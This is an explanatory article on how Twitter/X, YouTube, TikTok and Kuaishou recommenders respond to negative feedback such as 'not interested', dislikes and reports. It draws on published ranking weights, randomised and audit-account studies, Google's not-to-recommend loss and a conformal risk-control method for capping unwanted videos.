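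When $\varepsilon$ is 10 per cent, a behaviour that always indicates value gets an estimate of 90 per cent, and one that never does gets 10 per cent. The estimates move towards 50 per cent but keep their order. When $\varepsilon$ is 50 per cent, every behaviour gets the same estimate because the button no longer provides any information.

Mistakes do much more harm when they are correlated with other behaviour. In the invented example, suppose 90 more of the 100,000 likes are followed by a press of "See less often", because the friends who wrote those tweets set off too many alerts. The number of likes with a press rises from 10 to 100, and the estimated value of a like falls from 95 to 54 per cent. Ninety extra presses among a million notifications make a like look almost meaningless. Facebook's heavy hiders, some of whom hid posts they had liked, would have had this effect.

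People who never press the button distort the estimates only if they also differ from everyone else in other ways. Otherwise, they lower the press rate by the same proportion for every behaviour, and the comparisons hold. If half the users never press it and also like their friends' tweets out of politeness, they might value only half of the tweets they like. Their likes never coincide with a press, so the model treats them all as sincere. It still estimates a 95 per cent chance that a user values a tweet they like, when the true figure is about 73 per cent if the two groups give equal numbers of likes.

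Twitter also showed the button only in the app's notifications tab, so people who saw alerts only on their phone's home screen could not press it. The model had to learn about them from people who used the tab.

### A one-in-2,000 chance of a complaint

Most platforms rank posts with a simpler formula whose weights the company sets itself. A model predicts how likely a particular user is to take each action on a post, and the post's score is a weighted sum:

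$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ its weight. Twitter published its weights in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social media platform had done this before.

The published weights were 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, values that *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reuses in a simulation. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists negative feedback at −74 and a report at −369. Negative feedback covered blocking, muting and asking to see less, according to *Understanding the X Algorithm*, a guide from the marketing company Tweet Hunter.

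Take a post that a user has a 2 per cent chance of liking, a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to and a 0.05 per cent chance of giving negative feedback on:

| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 2% | 0.5 | +0.010 |
| Reply | 0.2% | 13.5 | +0.027 |
| Negative feedback | 0.05% | −74 | −0.037 |

The three terms cancel exactly, so a one-in-2,000 chance of a complaint offsets all the engagement the system expects. Complaints are so rare that they need a large weight to affect the score noticeably. With a weight of −0.5, a one-in-2,000 chance would subtract only 0.00025. But a large weight also magnifies prediction errors. If the model puts the chance of a complaint at one in 1,000 when it is really one in 2,000, the score falls from zero to −0.037.

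The system also makes these predictions for people who never complain, using their other behaviour and other users' clicks.

A user's own click had a separate and more predictable effect. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the 2023 code, explains that one "not interested" click multiplied the score of every post by that author by 0.2, for that user only. The multiplier then rose steadily to 1 over 140 days. Someone who clicked it on one post about football would therefore see much less of its author's other posts for months. Narayanan still welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds with a little effort, but he would have preferred clearer controls.

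### What X's 2026 code does with a complaint

Twitter had to publish the weights separately because they weren't in its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found 30 weight parameters in the older Twitter repository, all set to zero by default. The code limited the report weight to between −20,000 and 0, so a predicted report could never raise a post's score, but the penalty could be any size within that range.

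X released new ranking code in January 2026, but VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* noted that the exact weight of a report was still hidden. The May version, documented in X (2026), predicts "not interested", mute, block and report separately, gives these predictions negative weights and adds them to the same kind of sum. It also removes posts from accounts the user has muted or blocked before scoring. A mute therefore removes that author from the user's feed, and the system can also learn from it to predict which other posts people would mute.

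X added the working weights on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"; Antipov, 2026). *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives 0.5 for a like, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying a post's link. The weight on "not interested" was −43.2, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the code by an X user called Mick. With these weights, the post in the table would score −0.0016 if the whole 0.05 per cent chance of negative feedback were counted as "not interested".

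That small difference matters because of how X treats negative scores. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, explains that X squeezes all negative scores into a narrow band just above zero. Those posts stay in the same order relative to each other but rank below every post whose positive predictions outweigh its negative ones.

By early December, four increases had brought the weight on "not interested" to −55.72. The weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so one "not interested" now offsets about 79 likes, compared with 86 in August. Mick concluded that the penalty had grown, which is true only in comparison with the week before. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order of posts, so a larger negative weight doesn't always push a post further down. Such frequent adjustment supports Milli and colleagues' complaint that the right values for hand-set weights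 change as people use a platform differently. When Twitter made videos play automatically, for example, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest.

The December weights also don't match how serious each action is. Mick lists −58.8 for a mute, −31.2 for a block and −234 for a report, so a predicted block counts about half as much as a predicted mute, though blocking is the stronger step. A partial explanation, from the walk-through, is that X's weights account for how often people take each action as well as how much it matters, so a large weight may simply compensate for a rare action. Commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* also pointed out that outsiders can't confirm that X's servers run exactly what it publishes.

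### Reporting an opponent

The walk-through shows that the formula multiplies each weight, such as −234 for a report or 0.5 for a like, by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action. The formula does not subtract a fixed amount for each report a post has received. Many people wrongly concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes, which would mean that a few dozen organised users could bury an opponent's post.

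Organised reporting could still work, more slowly, if the reports enter the model's training data. The model would then predict a higher chance of a report when similar users are shown similar posts. Even a small increase would matter, because raising the predicted chance of a report by one in 10,000 lowers a post's score by 0.0234, as much as lowering the predicted chance of a like by almost five percentage points. The damage would probably be greatest among users who resemble the attackers and smallest among the author's regular readers. Reports may also prompt moderators to act, which the ranking formula does not cover.

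Narayanan warned in 2023 that people could use the published formula to suppress others' posts, but thought it too early to tell whether they would. The code alone isn't enough to tell whether anyone has succeeded. X could look for sudden bursts of reports from accounts that rarely see the author's posts, or give less weight to reports from people whose past reports moderators rejected. Either check would also discount some honest complaints, since someone who comes across a stranger's abuse usually hasn't seen many of that stranger's posts.

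### What people say they want

Even with a heavy penalty for complaints, Twitter's feed did not match what users said they wanted, particularly on politics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), a later study led by Milli, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with newest-first order and with a ranking by users' stated preferences for individual tweets. The engagement ranking selected more tweets that were emotional, partisan or hostile to the other political side than either alternative did. Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, people had spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with newest first.

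The study appeared less than two months after Twitter published its weights, so the ranking it examined probably already penalised predicted complaints. One possible reason this was not enough is that in 2023 a complaint offset only about five and a half replies. A post that angered people would therefore gain score if they replied six times as often as they pressed a negative button. With the August 2026 weights, the threshold is between eight and nine replies per "not interested". People naturally object to a post by replying to it, and many never get into the habit of pressing the button.

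Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's code, the label removes predicted replies from the score, though one switch that controls this is not public. This might deal with posts that beg for comments, but not with an ordinary political post that infuriates half its readers.

A newer study found a similar gap on X. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 randomly selected users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then compared posts from the accounts each person followed with those in the algorithm's "For You" feed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a person's values were more likely to be amplified into the feed than posts that agreed with them. People may still want to see posts that conflict with their values, as a pacifist may want to read what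 generals think.

Milli's later study found that ranking by stated preference might show people more content that reinforces what they already believe. Epstein, whose team built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values, likewise warns that such feeds could do little more than echo personal tastes. A "not interested" button can have the same effect if people press it on accurate posts that contradict their views.

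## YouTube: a randomised test of four buttons, and a model built to obey them

X's code shows how much weight a complaint carries in a formula, but not how much a user's feed changes after one. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, measured this on YouTube with volunteers. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reported that YouTube's buttons had some effect but let most unwanted videos through. University researchers who tested the same buttons with automated accounts found one of them far more effective. Google engineers have since described a model they trained to respond to dislikes.

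### One button with five possible effects

The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos and recommendations. What the button did depended on a random draw. For some people it sent YouTube a "dislike", and for others it sent "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from their watch history. For a fifth group it was a placebo and sent nothing. All five groups saw the same button, so differences between them should come from the signal and not from the kind of person who prefers a particular button. (A sixth group had no extra button, which let Mozilla study how often people give feedback without one.)

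Mozilla analysed data from 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. Only 6,147 of them, roughly a third of those who had the button, rejected a video, and they rejected an average of about five each. The researchers paired each rejected video with every video YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. If someone rejected a video attacking vaccines and was then recommended a cat video, a music video and another attack on vaccines, that would produce three pairs, the last of them bad.

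A pair was bad if the two videos were too similar under Mozilla's written policy. Twenty-four research assistants from the University of Exeter judged 44,434 pairs, and the team trained a model on their judgements to estimate similarity for all 163 million pairs. Mozilla's examples of bad pairs include two Fox News clips of Tucker Carlson on different subjects, and two lists of frightening film scenes from the same channel.

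"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, removal from history 29 per cent, "dislike" 12 per cent and "not interested" 11 per cent, according to Engadget's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ barely works, according to new study on recommendations*. These reductions are relative to the placebo group, whose rate of bad recommendations was about 2.3 per cent by the model's estimate. At that rate, a 43 per cent cut would leave 13 bad recommendations in every 1,000 instead of 23, and an 11 per cent cut would leave about 20. This conversion is rough because the comparisons between groups come from the hand-labelled pairs, which were not a random sample.

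Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the report's chapter on the experiment, says that in the placebo group about 0.4 per cent of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video. "Don't recommend channel" cut this to about 0.1 per cent, but some recommendations from the channel still appeared, even within the first week. All the buttons worked better on the home page than in the sidebar beside a playing video, possibly because YouTube already has a strong clue there about what the viewer wants.

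The true effects may be somewhat larger than these figures because people in every group could still use YouTube's own buttons. When people in the placebo group did so, they narrowed the gap between the groups.

### What people thought the buttons did

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people, whom it invited when they installed the extension, so their answers mostly describe YouTube's own controls. Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports that 39.3 per cent of those who had used the controls saw no change in their recommendations, 27.6 per cent saw a change and 23.0 per cent had mixed results. These people had chosen to install a tool for reporting regrettable videos, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most users.

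Many respondents expected YouTube to apply a rejection more broadly than it did. Among those with mixed results, about one in eight said "don't recommend channel" removed the channel but similar videos from other channels kept coming. Nearly a quarter said unwanted videos went away but later returned. One respondent kept rejecting music theory videos, and the share of the home page they took up fell from half to about a sixth. That is a bigger reduction than any of the four buttons achieved on average, but the respondent still complained that YouTube had only lowered the topic's priority.

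Some respondents thought they could control their recommendations better by changing what they watched than by using the buttons. Some avoided videos they wanted to see because they feared that one view would bring many similar ones. Others logged out before watching videos they didn't want YouTube to record.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez told the New York Times, "Our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints," according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. She said such filtering could create echo chambers and that Mozilla had not accounted for how YouTube's systems work.

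This is a serious objection to Mozilla's measure, because the researchers counted a later video as bad if it resembled a rejected one, without asking the participant whether it was unwanted. Someone might reject a Tucker Carlson clip about Canada and be glad to see the next one. If YouTube designed "not interested" to remove one video, an 11 per cent fall in similar videos is more than the button was meant to achieve. Mozilla acknowledges that one rejection may not justify suppressing a topic, and that what people watch afterwards may give YouTube good reason to recommend similar videos.

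But the reply doesn't explain why people kept getting videos from channels they had asked not to see. Some participants may have returned to a channel through a search, though Mozilla doubts that this accounts for every case. YouTube also encourages people to use one of the controls to avoid a topic. Its current help page, *Manage your recommendations and search results*, suggests removing a watched video from the history to reduce recommendations on the same topic. The page is vaguer about "not interested". The button removes the video, and the feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations", wording that is consistent with almost any experimental result.

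Because Mozilla assigned the signals at random, the experiment is good evidence of how much each one changed later recommendations in ordinary use. It can't show how many of the similar videos that YouTube still recommended were ones people minded, or whether YouTube's buttons did less than YouTube designed them to do.

### Up to forty rejections of one topic

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Liu, Wu and Resnick of the University of Michigan tested the buttons on whole topics. They used 140 audit accounts, which researchers automate to see how a platform responds. In August 2022 each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), atheist criticism of religion, left-wing US politics or right-wing US politics. It then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic, always by the same method. For example, an account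 assigned to "not interested" loaded the home page, pressed the button on the first video that came from a set list of channels on the topic, and reloaded the page. If the page had no such video, the account just reloaded it.

The researchers compared the first ten recommendations before and after. "Not interested" cut the topic's share of the home page by 88 per cent on average. For right-wing politics the share fell from 26 to 2 per cent, and for left-wing politics from 28 to 10 per cent. Accounts that only reloaded the page saw no significant change. Each share comes from only about 50 recommendations, so differences of a few points mean little, but "not interested" produced a significant fall in all four topics.

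The team also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. About 44 per cent did not know about the "not interested" button, and almost two-thirds did not know about "don't recommend channel". Nearly everybody knew about the dislike button, but of those who did and had received unwanted recommendations, only 38 per cent had used it to remove them.

| Button | Mozilla: similar recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: fall in the topic's share of the home page | US adult users who knew of it |
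|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones | 94% |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% | 51% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% |

Both sets of results can be right, because the audit accounts rejected similar videos far more often than people do. Mozilla's participants each rejected about five videos, on any mixture of subjects, while an audit account could reject dozens on a single topic within hours. As a rough illustration, if each press of "not interested" removed 11 per cent of the similar videos that remained, 18 presses would remove 88 per cent in total.

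The accounts also had no viewing history beyond 40 videos on one topic, and they watched nothing while pressing the button. A person may have years of viewing history, and may reject a political clip in the morning and watch a similar one that evening.

Repetition would also explain why the two studies nearly agree about "don't recommend channel". One press tells YouTube to stop recommending one channel, and pressing the button on other channels doesn't strengthen that instruction. In the audit, almost all the remaining videos on the topic came from similar channels that the accounts hadn't blocked, which was also what Mozilla's respondents had complained about. "Not interested" removed many videos from similar channels too. People nonetheless rated the channel button more effective than "not interested", at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.4, which fits Mozilla's results for real users better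 than the audit's results.

None of the methods had a significant effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video. The accounts always collected these recommendations while a video on the unwanted topic was playing, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the current video influences them more than earlier clicks do. Mozilla's weaker results for the sidebar are consistent with this explanation.

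### How far one rejection should reach

Hernandez's statement is hard to reconcile with the audit, in which persistent clicking removed almost all right-wing politics from the home page. Even if YouTube didn't build a viewpoint filter, a system that learns from each rejection can end up filtering out viewpoints.

A single rejection is weak evidence about a topic. Suppose, with invented figures, that one viewer in ten dislikes a topic. These viewers press "not interested" on 5 per cent of the videos about it, and everyone else does so on 0.5 per cent. If YouTube shows a viewer 20 of these videos and she rejects $k$ of them, the odds that she dislikes the topic are

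$$\frac{1}{9}\times\left(\frac{0.05}{0.005}\right)^{k}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.995}\right)^{20-k}$$

After one rejection, the probability is about 32 per cent, so she probably objected to something else. After two, it is 83 per cent, and after three, 98 per cent. Based on these figures, a recommender should cut back a little after the first rejection and sharply after the third.

The formula treats each press as separate evidence about the topic. A viewer who rejects three clips of the same presenter may only dislike him, whereas three rejections on unrelated channels are better evidence about the topic. There is also no single correct level at which to define a "topic". Somebody who rejects a list of frightening film scenes may be tired of lists, of horror or of that channel.

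The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If YouTube generalises too little, the viewer sees another unwanted video and can reject it, but if it generalises too much, she loses videos she would have enjoyed and has no way of noticing. This favours generalising cautiously in most cases, but not when each repeat does harm. For example, one of Mozilla's participants rejected a set of live webcams from Ukraine and later got a video about the removal of dead Russian soldiers.

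YouTube could learn why viewers press "not interested" by asking them. On a computer, they can choose "Tell us why" after pressing it, but the only reasons offered are that they have already watched the video or that they don't like it. They can't say that they are tired of the topic. The first reason is still useful because it identifies people who, like Facebook's archivers, are clearing away something they may have enjoyed.

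### Training a model not to recommend

Google's engineers let a model learn how widely to apply a user's rejection. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023) describe a system for an unnamed short-form content platform with billions of users. They cite Mozilla's report as evidence that people expect a quick response to negative feedback.

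Large recommenders usually work in two stages. A retrieval model picks a few hundred candidates from the catalogue, then a ranking model chooses among them. Engineers often train the retrieval model only on items that people responded well to and leave dislikes to the ranking model. The retrieval model can then keep proposing videos like those a user has rejected, and the ranking model has to filter them all out.

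The retrieval model represents a user's history as a list of numbers $s$ and each video $y$ as another list $v_y$. The probability that it recommends $y$ is

$$p(y\mid s)=\frac{\exp(s\cdot v_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(s\cdot v_{y'})}$$

where the sum runs over the whole catalogue. A video scores highly if its numbers match the user's. Wang and colleagues trained the model to reduce this loss:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i\in\text{pos}} r_i\log p(y_i\mid s_i)\;-\sum_{i\in\text{neg}} w_i\log\bigl(1-p(y_i\mid s_i)\bigr)$$

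The first sum falls when the model assigns higher probability to videos that people responded well to. The second, which the engineers call the "not-to-recommend" loss, falls when the model assigns lower probability to videos that people rejected. The weights $r_i$ and $w_i$ set how much each example counts.

Using $-\log(1-p)$ for rejected videos avoids the instability that can result from the simpler approach of keeping $\log p$ and reversing its sign. The slope of $\log p$ is $1/p$, so for a video with a one-in-a-million probability the slope is a million, and it keeps growing as training pushes the probability down. The slope of $-\log(1-p)$ is $1/(1-p)$, which stays close to 1 for such a video.

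The second sum contains only videos that somebody rejected, but it also affects other videos because similar videos tend to have similar numbers. When training lowers the match between a user and one prank video, it usually lowers the match with other prank videos too. The model also receives each user's past dislikes as part of the history behind $s$, so it can respond to a new dislike without being retrained. How far that response extends to other videos depends on patterns in the training data, such as whether people who dislike one prank video go on to dislike others.

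### Testing the response

The effect of a dislike is hard to isolate from ordinary logs, because users who dislike a video usually behave differently in other ways too. Wang and colleagues therefore simulated users who each worked through 49 recommended items at random. At the fiftieth, they split each simulation into two branches. The user watched for the same long time in both, but pressed dislike in only one. They then compared how many of the next recommendations in each branch came from the same creator or cluster of similar content.

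Over 2,000 simulations, the original model did not respond to dislikes because it did not receive them as input. Adding dislikes as input, without training on the new loss, reduced recommendations of similar content after a dislike by 22.7 per cent. Using both the input and the new loss reduced them by 60.8 per cent, and reduced recommendations from the same creator by 64.1 per cent.

This test isolates the effect of the click, which Mozilla's test could do only on average across people. But the simulation covers only the retrieval model and the next set of recommendations, and it can't show whether a 60 per cent reduction is what real users would want.

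In live tests the changes were much smaller. On the platform's home page, the new model lowered the rate of dislikes by 2.44 per cent, and repeated dislikes of the same creator by 9.6 per cent. The gap is partly because the ranking stage was already handling dislikes, and partly because many dislikes are a person's first objection to something, which no earlier click could have prevented. The fall in repeated dislikes is therefore the better measure of whether the system responded to feedback.

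A model trained to avoid dislikes might reduce clicks on that button without making people happier. The engineers had not trained the model on dismissals, so these provided a partial check. The number of people who dismissed items also fell by 2.05 per cent. In the full-screen feed, an estimate of unsatisfying consumption fell by 0.35 per cent, while satisfying consumption did not change.

The engineers tested skips, which are far more common than dislikes, as negative examples in the full-screen feed. Their measure of overall enjoyment rose by 0.4 per cent, and the number of people active for at least an hour a day rose by 0.61 per cent. Dislikes had mainly helped the system avoid bad recommendations, but skips also helped it find better ones.

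If YouTube's retrieval model ignored dislikes in 2022, as the original model in this paper did, it would help explain why the dislike button had so little effect in Mozilla's experiment. Neither Mozilla nor Google has published evidence that would settle this.

### What YouTube has changed since

In December 2025, YouTube tested a single thumbs-down for Shorts, its short videos, that combined "dislike" with "not interested", according to Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025). In June 2026, YouTube announced that it would remove the dislike button from Shorts altogether, explaining that a dislike could mean anything from poor sound to a matter of taste. Viewers can still choose "not interested" or "don't recommend this channel", and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that YouTube now asks viewers who choose "not interested" for specific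 reasons.

The reasons should make each rejection more useful, but YouTube may receive fewer of them because both options are in a menu behind three dots. People with the one-click button in Mozilla's extension gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people without the button. The difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla left out the heaviest users, which changed the figures to 50 and 23.

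Longer videos keep their dislike button. In October 2026 some users reported that it had moved into a menu there too, but Google said this happened only on videos those users had uploaded themselves (Schenck, 2026, *Put down your pitchforks*).

Users can also now state a preference before YouTube makes a bad recommendation. Android Authority's *YouTube now lets you create a 'custom feed' about anything you want* (2026) reported in May that Americans could describe a feed in their own words. YouTube later let people with the feature keep up to eight such feeds, according to Social Media Today. In a written request, users can specify whether they are tired of one presenter or of politics in general. But the videos they watch in a custom feed also enter their ordinary watch history and may influence the main home page.

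## TikTok and Kuaishou: when what people say conflicts with what they watch

Unlike the audit accounts on YouTube, people may watch a video to the end and then reject it, or reject a topic and go back to it a month later. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what their choices imply they want a revealed preference. Both can mislead. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people do not always act rationally, and that their answers can depend on the wording of the question. Stated and revealed preferences conflict especially often on TikTok, which relies heavily on how long people watch.

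### Copying an account's history

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used automated accounts to test the main feed of TikTok's mobile app. Such accounts are hard to compare, because TikTok's feed is partly random and two accounts that behave alike soon have different histories. The researchers therefore cloned accounts. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok about what an account had watched and skipped, altered them to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them.

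To check that this worked, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They fetched the next 200 videos for each account without telling TikTok whether anyone had watched them. The clones got about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each topic had five runs, and each run had three phases of 200 videos. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, then browsed the feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5 per cent of the feed, and fitness reached 38 per cent. Accounts that skipped everything got feeds with 8.5 per cent cooking, 1.5 per cent fitness and 1.5 per cent sports betting.

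The second phase tested two ways to get rid of the topic, using four clones of that account. Two clones skipped every video, and the other two watched each video on the topic and then pressed "Not interested". In the third phase, one account from each pair went back to watching the topic while the other carried on as before.

### Watching a video, then rejecting it

Before the full experiment, the researchers ran a smaller test on cooking videos, with two cloned accounts for each behaviour. Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 per cent for those that skipped it and 4.75 per cent for those that pressed "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no history.

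The accounts that pressed the button had first watched each cooking video, as had the accounts at 30.5 per cent. The only difference between the two groups was the press, so pressing the button outweighed the viewing. In the full experiment, pressing worked significantly better than skipping in three of five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. The other runs showed no clear difference.

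Users may find that pressing "Not interested" affects their feed less than watching a video does. Li and colleagues interviewed users, mostly about Chinese apps, and one said that finishing a single long video affected her feed so strongly that she had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times. Another preferred to swipe past unwanted posts because she thought that many presses might stop a post from reaching people who needed it. TikTok keeps the option in the share menu or behind a long press, where some users will never find it.

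Skipping is easier, but its effect seems to depend on the topic. The Washington Post analysed the viewing histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users. For each video they watched or skipped, it compared how many of the 50 videos before and the 50 after were on the same topic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025) reports that it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one full video about cats or politics, and 2.2 for mental health. TikTok called the method incomplete. The histories also can't show what would have happened if the same person had acted differently, which cloning is meant to test.

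### When the topic comes back

Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that resumed watching got significantly more of the topic than its partner that kept rejecting it:

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The test for a relapse was strict, so smaller returns don't appear in the table. If the account that kept rejecting the topic got ten such videos out of 200, its partner needed at least 25 to count as a relapse. Five runs are also too few to show that the topics differ. Sports betting may have come back less often because it is rare on TikTok, which left the accounts with few betting videos to start watching again.

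Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that people would get the same results. Their accounts never liked, shared or commented on anything, and they rejected a single topic more persistently than a person would. They also took up no new interests, whereas a person who tires of cooking may start watching videos about gardening, which would help displace the cooking videos. TikTok may also change how strongly it responds to the button. A statistically significant fall in unwanted videos can still disappoint someone who expected them to stop.

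### A changed mind or a lapse

Whether a relapse is a fault depends on why the person started watching again. A woman who rejected cooking videos while on a diet may want them back when it ends, and a feed that ignored her viewing would keep acting on an outdated preference. A man trying to give up gambling may send TikTok the same sequence of signals by pressing "Not interested" on betting videos for a week and then watching three of them late one night.

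Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host. A guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. Their mathematical model divides each user into an impulsive self, which continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a forward-looking self, which decides whether to stay only when the impulsive self has no interest. Longer sessions can mean the content is better or the impulsive self is making more of the decisions. Even a platform that cared only about its users' welfare could therefore make them worse off by giving them more of what they watch.

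In the model, the forward-looking self's preferences count as the person's real ones. This assumption is reasonable for the gambler, but someone who rejects comedy clips in a burst of self-improvement may be right to go back to them.

Some evidence suggests that following people's considered preferences leaves them more satisfied. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one model to predict which news articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. In an experiment with 6,488 people, they compared the two kinds of recommendation among the 2,504 participants for whom the models would have chosen different articles. People chose to read the "ideal" article 40 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the "actual" one, and enjoyed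 it less. But they felt better off after reading it (3.91 out of 7, compared with 3.20) and would have paid more for the service. Each person read only one article, so the experiment can't show whether they would still prefer such a feed after a month.

Mistakenly showing gambling videos again could harm the gambler far more than wasting a minute of their time. One participant in *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder* recalled that a combination of direct and indirect marketing led to a relapse during an earlier attempt to abstain. For *‘I Battle With This Gambling Addiction Every Day’*, McCarthy, Pitt and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Australians recovering from gambling harm, who described pervasive gambling marketing as a barrier to recovery. These are small interview studies about marketing, not recommended videos, but they make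 the danger plausible.

MNAPG, a Minnesota organisation that runs a problem-gambling helpline, advises people to press "not interested" or "report" on gambling adverts, saying this will stop the algorithm showing anything similar. The TikTok audit did not test adverts, but its results for ordinary videos suggest that this promise is too strong, since betting videos returned in one of the five runs that used the button and two of the five that used skipping.

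MNAPG also suggests muting words such as "casino" and "sportsbook". This suits someone trying to quit, because a word filter doesn't weaken when he watches a betting video. It will miss some content, though. Boys and young men interviewed for the Gambling Commission's *Lived experiences of gambling in teenage boys and young men* said much of the gambling content in their feeds came as memes and jokes, which may not contain the muted words.

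A platform could treat the two cases differently by letting renewed viewing override an ordinary "not interested", but not a request to stop seeing gambling altogether. That request would stand until the user withdrew it. TikTok's "Manage Topics" menu now lets people adjust how much they see of 12 topics, but mental health isn't one of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The same article quotes a woman with obsessive compulsive disorder who said that TikTok kept sending her videos about her symptoms and that clicking "not interested" no longer seemed to work.

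### How long people watch the videos they report

In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of records from 2022 for a sample of 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app that over 300 million people use daily. About 29 per cent had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. Of these users, 60 per cent rejected fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw.

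In the study, people watched the same proportion of a video whether or not they rejected it. In both groups, many views ended almost at once and a smaller number lasted for about the whole video. Watch time was therefore almost useless for predicting which videos people would reject. A recommender that maximises watch time has no particular tendency to avoid those videos.

Videos that people saw twice show this. When people rejected a video only on the second viewing, they had watched it for an average of 0.5 seconds the first time and 10.7 seconds the second. When they rejected it neither time, the second viewing averaged 10.5 seconds. De Toni and colleagues suggest that people may examine a video more closely before they report it. Reaching the button also takes several taps, which may account for some of the extra time.

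The researchers also propose using very short views as an early sign of unwanted or harmful content. This is hard to reconcile with their main result. If people leave rejected and ordinary videos equally early, an early exit doesn't help tell them apart.

### Capping the share of unwanted videos

De Toni and colleagues used these records to test a way of keeping unwanted videos below a chosen limit without retraining the existing recommender. They adapted it from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which sets out a general method for limiting a model's average error.

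The recommender first scores every candidate video for a particular user. The method removes candidates that score below a threshold $\lambda$, and the platform shows the highest-scoring videos that remain, up to 20 in the experiments. The risk of a list is the share of its videos that the user rejects. The platform chooses a limit $\alpha$ for the average risk, such as 2 per cent.

To find the right threshold, the platform takes $n$ past cases that it did not use for training and in which it knows what people rejected. For each possible threshold, it works out the average share of rejected videos, $\hat R(\lambda)$. It then picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

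$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

The left-hand side is the average that would result if the next user rejected every video on the list. Allowing for this worst case makes the limit hold, on average, for new users. With a limit of 2 per cent and 99 past cases, the average among those cases can be at most about 1 per cent. With 999 cases it can be 1.9 per cent, because one fully rejected list raises the average less.

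The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the past ones and raising the threshold never raises the risk. Simply removing low-scoring videos can break the second condition. Suppose a list has four videos and the unwanted one has the highest score. Raising the threshold removes the three good videos first, so the unwanted share rises from 25 to 100 per cent. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a standard repair, which counts each list at the worst risk it would reach at that threshold or any higher one. This restores the guarantee, but in the example only an empty list would meet a 2 per cent limit.

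De Toni and colleagues therefore filled the gaps with videos that the user had already seen and not rejected. When they allowed any such video, the share of unwanted videos exceeded the limit, because people rejected some videos the second time. When they allowed only videos that the user had watched for at least some time on the first viewing, the share stayed at or below the limit in tests on the Kuaishou records, and the ranking suffered less than when the method only removed videos. Both versions lost some new videos that people would have liked.

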